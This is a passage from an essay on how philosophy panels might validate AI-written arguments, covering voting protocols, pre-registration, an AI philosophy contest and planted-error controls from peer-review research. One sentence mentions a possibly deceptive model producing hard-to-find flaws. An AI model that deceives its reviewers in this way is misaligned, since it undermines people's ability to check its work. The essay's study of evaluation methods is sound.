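A philosophy panel mostly votes, and discussion affects votes differently from estimates. People in a majority seldom change sides, so those who switch usually join it, and the majority grows whether or not it is right. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, give the example of a team deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it, when building would cost less. Before discussion, the members' average estimate for building is $132,500 and 60% vote to buy. Afterwards, the average estimate has improved to $120,000, but 80% vote to buy. Becker and colleagues advise groups that must decide by voting to keep the votes independent.

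Discussion before judging could have a large effect on a panel. If ten of the imagined reviewers judge separately and make unrelated mistakes, at least eight will endorse 38% of sound arguments and 0.5% of unsound ones, a ratio of about 79. If they talk first instead, and two of the others switch to endorsing whenever six or more start out in favour, at least eight will endorse 85% of sound arguments and 9.5% of unsound ones. The ratio falls to about 9, although the reports will look more unanimous.

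### Fixing the rules in advance

Organisers also make choices that private voting doesn't constrain. Pre-registration requires them to publish the design, the measures and the decision rule before collecting any judgements. This stops them from deciding afterwards what counts as success, though it can't make reviewers more careful.

One such choice is whether to publish. If seven of ten reviewers must endorse an argument, 65% of sound arguments pass and 2.6% of unsound ones do, so a sound argument is 25 times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If a company quietly convened five panels for each argument and announced any success, 99% of its sound arguments would get through, but so would 12% of its unsound ones, and a sound argument would be only 8 times as likely to pass. The company could still truthfully report each time that seven out of ten independent philosophers had agreed.

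The meaning of "endorsed" can also change, because philosophers' standards can shift as AI improves, as they may have done in the three-year study that Weinberg describes. If a panel's question is vague, an organiser who dislikes the result can say that the reviewers meant something else by the word, and the reviewers may indeed have changed what they meant between January and June.

The organisers also need a rule about language models, since Weinberg notes that AI-written referee reports have already appeared in philosophy. A complete ban is simple but hard to enforce, and it tempts reviewers to hide their use of AI. Requiring them to log that use keeps a record of it but still lets the same model influence everybody. It seems best to ban AI until each reviewer has submitted a first verdict, and to require a log after that.

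### A protocol for one statement

According to the essay's second premise, a promisee's claim lasts until the promiser meets it or the promisee releases the promiser from it. To test this premise, the organisers could register these rules.

1. Publish the exact wording of the premise and of the essay's argument for it. Reviewers say separately whether the premise is true and whether the argument supports it. This prevents the organisers from adding up endorsements of different things.
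2. Record which system wrote the essay, on what instructions, and how many drafts they discarded. Otherwise it might be the most persuasive of fifty.
3. Draw ten reviewers at random from a published list, such as everyone who has written about promises or rights in 20 named journals since 2015, with at most one former student of any supervisor. Report how many declined. The draw keeps the organisers from inviting sympathisers, and the limit on students reduces shared blind spots.
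4. Conceal the source, and send philosophers' essays along with the AI's. This guards against label effects.
5. Ask each reviewer for her view of the premise before she reads anything, which separates people the essay persuaded from people who already agreed.
6. Forbid the use of language models until the first verdict is in, and require a full log of prompts and replies afterwards. Ten reviewers who consult one model may supply only one opinion.
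7. Collect first verdicts privately. Each includes a probability that the premise is true, with a lower and an upper bound, and written reasons, among them the best counterexample the reviewer tried. "I couldn't check it" is an allowed answer and doesn't count as an endorsement. David would have had nobody to follow, and Bernard would have had to find the second premise.
8. Circulate the reasons without names or totals, and let the reviewers question one another in writing under pseudonyms. A counterexample that one person found can then reach the rest without her rank attached to it.
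9. Collect second verdicts privately, with an explanation of any change. A reviewer who has switched sides only because she was outnumbered will find this awkward to write.
10. Call the premise endorsed only if at least seven of the ten say it is true and that the argument supports it, in both rounds. Missing answers count against it. This fixes the threshold and stops the discussion from manufacturing a majority.
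11. Publish all the verdicts and reasons by a set date, whatever the result, so that failures don't disappear.

The tenth rule deliberately lets discussion defeat a premise but not rescue one. A first-round count alone would ignore a reviewer who found a fatal counterexample that nine others missed, and a second-round count alone would favour whichever side started ahead. The drawbacks are that an eloquent critic can defeat a sound argument, and that a third of sound arguments fail in the first round anyway. For validation, mistaken failures seem preferable to mistaken successes, because a premise that fails remains open to further argument, while a mistaken success may lead people to stop checking it.

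Even a panel that follows every rule can pass many unsound arguments. Suppose it reviews 100 arguments from the AI system described earlier, of which 20 are sound. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, the first round would pass about 13 of the sound arguments and 2 of the 80 unsound ones. But if 40 of the unsound arguments have flaws so well hidden that reviewers endorse them as often as sound ones, and nobody endorses the other 40 because their flaws are obvious, the same ten reviewers would pass about 13 sound arguments and 26 unsound ones. Better procedure removes deference and the organisers' discretion, but it can't supply an objection that nobody on the panel can think of. If a rare reviewer does think of one, the discussion gives them a chance to tell the others.

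### What does not carry over from forecasting

The protocol gives every reviewer the same weight. Cooke would consider this wasteful, because his model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers are already known. Philosophy has few such questions. One could ask reviewers whether an argument is valid, what Kant wrote about promises to the dead, or what share of their colleagues believe in free will, but someone might get every one right and still be a poor judge of whether claims outlast their holders. The perfect logician imagined earlier, whose endorsements were weak evidence, would do very well on questions about validity and might end up with most of the weight. Arguments with planted flaws come closer to what Cooke needs, although they test only for flaws that somebody already knows about.

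Wintle and colleagues could also check their groups' predictions against actual replications, so they would have found out if a method did badly. Nobody will ever check a panel's verdict on the premise about claims against an outcome, so the organisers can't learn whether rule 8 helped or hurt. Even for journal articles, Marcoci and colleagues say the benefits of structured elicitation in peer review are an open empirical question.

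Averaging is also less useful in philosophy than in guessing a number, where people can err on both sides and their errors partly cancel. If five philosophers think the premise is true and five think claims die with their holders, nobody has defended a position halfway between. The organisers can average probabilities instead, but five reviewers at 90% and five at 10% have the same average as ten who are undecided. The average can therefore hide a sharp disagreement, so the protocol has the organisers publish every verdict. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that herding is stronger still on matters of opinion with no defined correct answer. They didn't test this, but if it is true, private first verdicts matter more in philosophy than in the studies cited in their favour.

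Philosophers can still use the IDEA procedure. The participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues, which aren't quantities that anyone could look up. They scored the issues privately and anonymously, discussed them without seeking consensus, and scored them again. Marcoci and colleagues also recommend looking beyond people with the usual credentials, because status and publications are unreliable signs of good judgement. For a premise about promises to the dead, a few contract lawyers or anthropologists would bring assumptions that philosophers don't share. They might also be worse at checking the argument, and the organisers couldn't easily tell without seed questions.

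### The AI Philosophy Competition

The largest current attempt to have philosophers judge AI philosophy is a contest organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. Its stated purpose, quoted in *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026), is to gauge AI's philosophical capabilities in a way that philosophers can follow. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, mainly AI-generated with some human guidance, each with a report on how they produced it. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 is available for creative methods.

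The competition does well on the second rule, because the methodology reports should show where the ideas came from and how much a human contributed, although entrants write these reports themselves. Weinberg received an email, which he suspected might be a joke, from an AI agent called Clips. It had an essay ready but lacked the human "custodian" that the rules require to submit it. According to its methodology note, a DeepSeek model had written the essay in one session with no premises from a human. The organisers would have had to take that on trust, as they will with the other entries. Clips also complained that the contest can show only what AI does "when a human vouches". That is a fair point about selection, since a person who vouches for an essay has presumably decided it was worth entering.

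The contest fails the fourth rule by design, because Chalmers, Greaves and the other judges know that every entry is mainly an AI's work. Their ranking may still be fair if knowing this shifts every essay's mark by the same amount. But nobody will be able to separate their opinion of the essays from their opinion of AI. If they call the winner impressive, they may mean impressive for a machine, and because the contest includes no human essays, nobody can tell how the winner would have ranked against them.

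A prize is also not an endorsement, since some essay will come first even if all the arguments are unsound. The organisers could still get some validation from the exercise with little extra work. They could ask each judge to record, before conferring, whether she accepts the winning essay's conclusion and which premise she trusts least, and then publish the answers. They could also put the three best essays through a protocol like the one above, with other reviewers and matched essays by philosophers.

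The Marc Sanders Foundation's two prizes in the philosophy of mind come closer to a comparison. Weinberg thinks one aim is to compare philosophers who work with AI to those who work without it. Entrants decide for themselves whether AI helped them substantially enough to report, and the foundation trusts them to disclose that help and their prompts, so it will have something like the log in rule 6. But comparing the two winners would be misleading if one contest attracts more entries. If the essays were equally good on average, and one contest had 300 and the other 100, the best essay overall would come from the larger contest 75% of the time. Comparing a random sample of essays from each contest would be fairer.

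## Planted errors and control items as tests of checking

The protocol's eleven rules would stop David from following his colleagues, but they can't show whether anybody on the panel tested the second premise. To find out, organisers can mix the real essays with control items, which are texts of known quality. Some of these should contain a planted error, a serious flaw inserted deliberately.

Suppose the essay on promises had kept its bedside scene and stated author but made an argument that fails. Anna would have had a good chance of rejecting it, while the other three readers might well have endorsed it as before. A reviewer who keeps endorsing flawed texts isn't checking them well enough, whatever the reason.

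### How many planted errors reviewers find

Medical journals have tested their referees with planted errors since at least the 1990s. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript describing an invented trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent reports commented on two of them on average.

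Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

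No AI had written any of these papers, and Okike's reviewers also missed most of the errors he planted, even when they saw no famous names. So a philosopher who misses a flaw in an AI's essay may not be deferring to the AI, since she may miss most flaws whoever wrote the essay.

These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors. She listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a longer list. They never asked, so counting errors would have scored her three out of eight, even though her review gave the editors enough reason to reject the paper. Okike likewise told Retraction Watch that the errors planted in his study were meant to be subtle and that his reviewers may have been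 concentrating on larger issues.

A panel's verdict on a paper matters more than the number of flaws it finds, so each flawed control should contain only one flaw. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw, and noticing one doesn't change her chance of noticing another. If a paper has nine flaws, she will find at least one 96% of the time, so she will nearly always have grounds to reject it. If it has only one, she will miss it 70% of the time. An AI's essay with one bad step in otherwise careful prose is much more like the paper with a single flaw.

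Planted errors can also reveal whether reviewers share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so pooling helped a lot. But if the eleven systems listed in his results had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and all eleven missed the same seven. These were hidden flaws of the kind that made a panel of ten worth little more than one reviewer. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something a careful reader should have asked for.

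### Five flaws to plant in a philosophical essay

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind with philosophers as reviewers. The essay on promises suggests what the flaws could look like:

- **An invalid step.** "If the dead could release us, our promises to them might lapse. They can't release us. So our promises to them never lapse." The promises might lapse for some other reason.
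- **A shift in a word's meaning.** "The father always said that the house would stay in the family, and nobody has ever defeated that claim. A claim that nobody has defeated still binds his daughter." The first claim is an assertion and the second is a right.
- **A counterexample left unanswered.** An essay for the opposite conclusion says that we owe nothing to anyone who can't complain. It mentions that patients in comas can't complain, and moves on to its next point.
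- **A misreported source.** The essay cites a survey as showing that most people feel bound by promises to the dead, when the survey put the figure at 40%.
- **A premise that assumes the conclusion.** "Death cancels no promise, because a person's death leaves everything that others promised her exactly as binding as before."

In real controls, organisers would have to hide these in several pages of competent prose. They can make the third kind harder by leaving out any mention of the coma patients, so that the reviewer has to think of them herself. Litvak's results suggest that reviewers will do worst on this version, at least if philosophers resemble AI systems in this respect.

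The same flaws should appear in essays for both conclusions. In *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers read manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and they were strongly biased against results that conflicted with their own theoretical views. If every flawed control defended promises to the dead, a philosopher who thinks that rights die with their holders would reject them all because they disagreed with the conclusion, and would appear to be checking the arguments well.

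### Confirming that a flaw is real

Philosophers could easily disagree about whether a planted flaw is a flaw, so someone has to confirm each one before the panel sees it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *FindTheFlaws*, when they assembled sound and flawed solutions in fields from medicine to law. Three attorneys read each sentence of the legal arguments. The researchers counted a sentence as flawed if at least two attorneys objected and as correct if none did. They left the rest, about a fifth of the sentences, out of their tests, even though the attorneys specialised in the relevant law. Organisers can expect to discard at least as large a share of planted flaws in philosophy.

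Researchers could start with an essay in which specialists on both sides of the question find nothing wrong, then change one thing. They would then show the change to two or more other specialists, including one who accepts the essay's conclusion and one who rejects it, and ask whether it breaks the argument. Showing these specialists the flaw is better than asking them to find it, because otherwise the test would include only flaws that are easy to find. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a step is invalid once somebody has formalised it, and anyone can compare a misreported source with the original.

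A reviewer may also reject a control for a reason that nobody planned. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert errors into machine-learning papers that a leading conference had accepted. In a worse paper, a reviewer might have found a genuine error and lost marks for missing the planted one. Philosophers find problems in almost everything, so the organisers need each reviewer's reasons as well as her verdict. When Recchia and colleagues had clinicians judge an AI model's answers to hard medical questions, the clinicians' account of what was wrong matched the reference experts' in only 34% of the flawed answers that the researchers scored.

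Reviewers may find a flaw especially hard to see when they agree with the conclusion. Recchia and colleagues also used arguments with correct conclusions about whether a computer program worked but faulty explanations. For these arguments, two programmers' accounts of the problem matched only 26% of the time, although programmers were right about 98% of the time on whether a program worked. Recchia and colleagues think some of this mismatch comes from real ambiguity about what counts as the error.

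### Why the panel also needs sound controls

A reviewer who rejects everything will reject every flawed control, so rejections alone don't show that a reviewer is checking. In the *BMJ* trial reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers who had used a self-taught training package rejected the second paper 92% of the time, compared with 76% for untrained reviewers, and also found more errors in it. About six months after the training, they still rejected more often, by 91% to 74%, but their lead in finding errors was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the training had mainly made them stricter. All three papers were bad, so the trial doesn't show how many good papers they would have rejected.

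Litvak acknowledges that his test has the same gap. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, and he didn't measure how many of those comments were wrong.

Sound controls are harder to write than flawed ones because reviewers dispute the premises of most interesting arguments in philosophy. Organisers can avoid this problem by choosing modest conclusions. For example, a sleeping neighbour can't release anyone from a promise, yet a promise to feed her cat still binds while she sleeps. So a promise doesn't lapse merely because the promisee is temporarily unable to release the promiser. Few philosophers would reject that argument. If the conclusion were instead that a promise doesn't lapse even when the promisee will never wake, the premises would no longer support it. The two versions make a good pair of controls because a reviewer can tell them apart only by following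 the argument.

### Sensitivity and leniency

With both sound and flawed controls, the organisers can measure two rates for each reviewer. Her hit rate is the share of sound controls she endorses, and her false-alarm rate is the share of flawed controls she endorses. Her discriminating power on the controls is her hit rate divided by her false-alarm rate.

The two rates also separate how well a reviewer tells sound arguments from flawed ones, which is her sensitivity, from how readily she endorses anything, which is her leniency. Psychologists often measure sensitivity as

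d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and 84% at one standard deviation above it. A reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of argument apart has a d′ of zero, however many she endorses. The first four rows below are invented, and the last gives the results for Recchia and colleagues' clinicians.

| Reviewer | Endorses if sound | Endorses if flawed | Ratio for an endorsement | Ratio for a refusal | d′ |
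|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 47% | 16% | 2.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| The imagined reviewer | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| Lenient | 87% | 59% | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| Less sensitive | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Clinicians | 92% | 56% | 1.7 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

The first three reviewers are equally good at telling arguments apart, but an endorsement from the strict one is worth about twice as much as one from the lenient one. If reviewers rate their confidence from 0 to 100, organisers can correct for leniency by counting only ratings above a threshold, which they set using one set of controls before looking at any real verdicts. Changing the threshold cannot improve a reviewer's ability to tell arguments apart.

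The clinicians accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which sounds alarming, but they were more sensitive than the imagined reviewer. They were also very lenient, so their refusals were informative. A wrong answer was about five and a half times as likely as a right one to draw a refusal. (There were only 62 right answers, of which they refused about five, so this figure is rough.)

### What eight endorsements out of ten are worth

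The panel of ten that split eight to two over the argument about promises had a combined ratio of 55, on the assumption that each member performed like the imagined reviewer. Suppose the organisers now test that assumption, and the panel's members turn out to endorse 80% of the sound controls and 60% of the flawed ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the ratio is

(0.80/0.60)⁸ × (0.20/0.40)² ≈ 2.5

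which raises the chance that the argument is sound from 20% to 38%, instead of 93%. The verdicts haven't changed. The organisers have only found out how easily these reviewers endorse a bad argument.

The ratio of 2.5 is itself an estimate. If each of the ten reviewers reads ten flawed controls, the resulting 100 verdicts will give the 60% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A true rate of 50% would give a ratio of 6.9, and a true rate of 70% would give 1.3, so the chance that the argument is sound could be from 24% to 63%. Ten flawed essays of 3,000 words, plus as many sound ones, are also a lot for each reviewer to read. Organisers could use controls of a page or two, or recruit more philosophers from the same published list to read a few controls each.

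If the panel itself reads enough controls, the organisers can count how often exactly eight of its ten members endorse one, instead of assuming that the members' mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes are unrelated, this should happen for about 12 of 40 sound controls and 5 of 40 flawed ones. If it happens for 12 and 8, the ratio of sound to flawed is 1.5, probably because the reviewers miss the same flaws. With so few controls, though, the difference between five and eight could be chance.

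### Adding source labels to the controls

Organisers can't tell from a false-alarm rate of 60% whether the reviewers deferred to the system or looked for the flaw and missed it. They can distinguish the two by varying what reviewers know about the source. An AI system drafts all the controls, sound and flawed, and the organisers tell a random half of the reviewers that it did. They tell the other half nothing about the source, which avoids telling anyone anything false.

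Suppose the reviewers who know about the AI endorse 80% of the sound controls and 60% of the flawed ones, while the others endorse 70% and 35%, as the imagined reviewer does. The label then cuts refusals of flawed controls from 65% to 40%, turning 25 of every 65 refusals (38%) into endorsements. It cuts refusals of sound controls from 30% to 20%, turning 10 of every 30 (33%) into endorsements. These two figures estimate how often reviewers who would otherwise refuse defer to the system. If deference is the cause, the figures should be about equal, because someone who defers doesn't know which arguments are sound.

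If the AI label raised endorsements of flawed controls but not of sound ones, reviewers might still be reading the arguments but looking less carefully for mistakes. If it cut endorsements of both by a fifth, some reviewers would be rejecting AI work without reading it.

The controls can even expose biases that cancel out on real essays. If 42% of a panel endorsed everything by a leading AI system and the rest refused to endorse any of it, the AI label would lower endorsements of sound controls from 70% to 42% and raise endorsements of flawed ones from 35% to 42%.

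If deference is strong, this test needs far fewer people than a test on real essays. The organisers need about 60 verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 60% on the flawed controls, compared with about 750 to detect a seven-point drop on real essays.

A label can't identify readers like Bernard, who never thought about the author. To identify them, the organisers can prepare each flawed control with and without its bedside scene. If more reviewers endorse the version with the scene, the extra endorsements measure the effect of its charm, just as the label measures deference.

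### Whether planted flaws are too easy

An AI system's unintended errors may be much harder to find than the errors that organisers insert. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them, and he had to start deleting text to make the test difficult. He also warns that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers. Recchia and colleagues accept that their inserted flaws may differ from those a deceptive model would produce.

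Given this objection, organisers can't certify a panel because it scores well on easy controls, but they can still disqualify one that scores badly. If reviewers endorse 60% of essays with easy flaws, they will presumably endorse at least 60% of those with hard ones, which caps their ratio at about 1.7.

Organisers can also collect natural flaws. The wrong medical answers in *FindTheFlaws* were a model's own mistakes. An organiser could similarly have specialists spend weeks on an AI system's earlier essays, then keep those in which they all agree on a fatal error. These essays would still be a selected sample, since they contain only errors that somebody found, but they are closer to what the panel will face.

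### Whether reviewers behave differently when they expect a test

Reviewers who know about the controls may read more suspiciously. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched for the test papers and found the published originals. According to Schroter and colleagues, these reviewers either assumed the papers must be good or realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder.

Other evidence on this is mixed. One group in Godlee and colleagues' trial didn't know it was in a study, yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found. Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians partway through that the model did poorly on this set of questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and that clinician matched the answer key more often. A pool of nine others didn't change.

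Extra suspicion among reviewers is acceptable as long as it applies to every text. If reviewers know that some texts are controls but can't tell which, they have to read the AI's real essay with the same care, so the rates measured on the controls apply to it too. Those rates wouldn't carry over to a panel without controls, where reviewers might relax. Organisers should also avoid making most of the texts flawed, since reviewers who noticed might start rejecting by default.

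### Consent

Okike's team did not want reviewers to know they were in a study. MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review* records how the team justified this to a university ethics committee, which approved it. Reviewers could opt out beforehand. The invented paper described a kind of team training that nobody could adopt immediately, and the researchers told the reviewers afterwards that it was invented so that nobody would act on its results. They also did not pre-register the study, in case a reviewer came across the entry.

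A philosophy panel doesn't need that much secrecy. When the organisers invite reviewers, they can say that some of the texts contain deliberate errors, that they will reveal which ones at the end, and that they will pay reviewers for their time. Reviewers can then give informed consent to everything except which texts contain the errors. Some will decline. In the *BMJ* trial, which told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, 48% of the 1,256 reviewers whom the researchers considered took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. Organisers can still pre-register by filing a dated plan that stays sealed until all the verdicts are in.

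Researchers should tell participants at the end which items contained planted errors. Otherwise, a philosopher who accepted a flawed control item might go on believing its conclusion or repeat a false survey result in a lecture.

### Premises that nobody can plant

The essay on promises depends on the premise that claims outlast their holders. If the essay fails, the most likely reason is that this premise is false. Organisers can't plant that error, because philosophers disagree about whether it is an error. Reviewers who catch every planted flaw may still miss it, so the ratio of 2.5 is probably too generous for an argument that depends on such a premise.

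In formal areas, organisers can come somewhat closer by using premises that specialists once found obvious and later refuted. Gottlob Frege built his logic on a principle implying that every condition defines a set, and Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that this principle leads to a contradiction. That example is too well known among philosophers to use, but decision theory and the study of voting contain less famous ones, such as sets of individually attractive principles that were later proved inconsistent. A reviewer who accepts one of these has made the kind of mistake the test is meant to detect, on a question that has an answer. Ethics has few such cases, and none of them are about the dead.

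For the premise itself, organisers can use the both-sides test to see whether reviewers simply accept whichever essay they read. They should also report the panel's verdict on the essay's reasoning and sources separately from the number of reviewers who believe that a claim outlasts its holder. The verdict should appear with the hit and false-alarm rates from the controls. The number should appear without an error rate, because nobody knows how to measure one for that belief.
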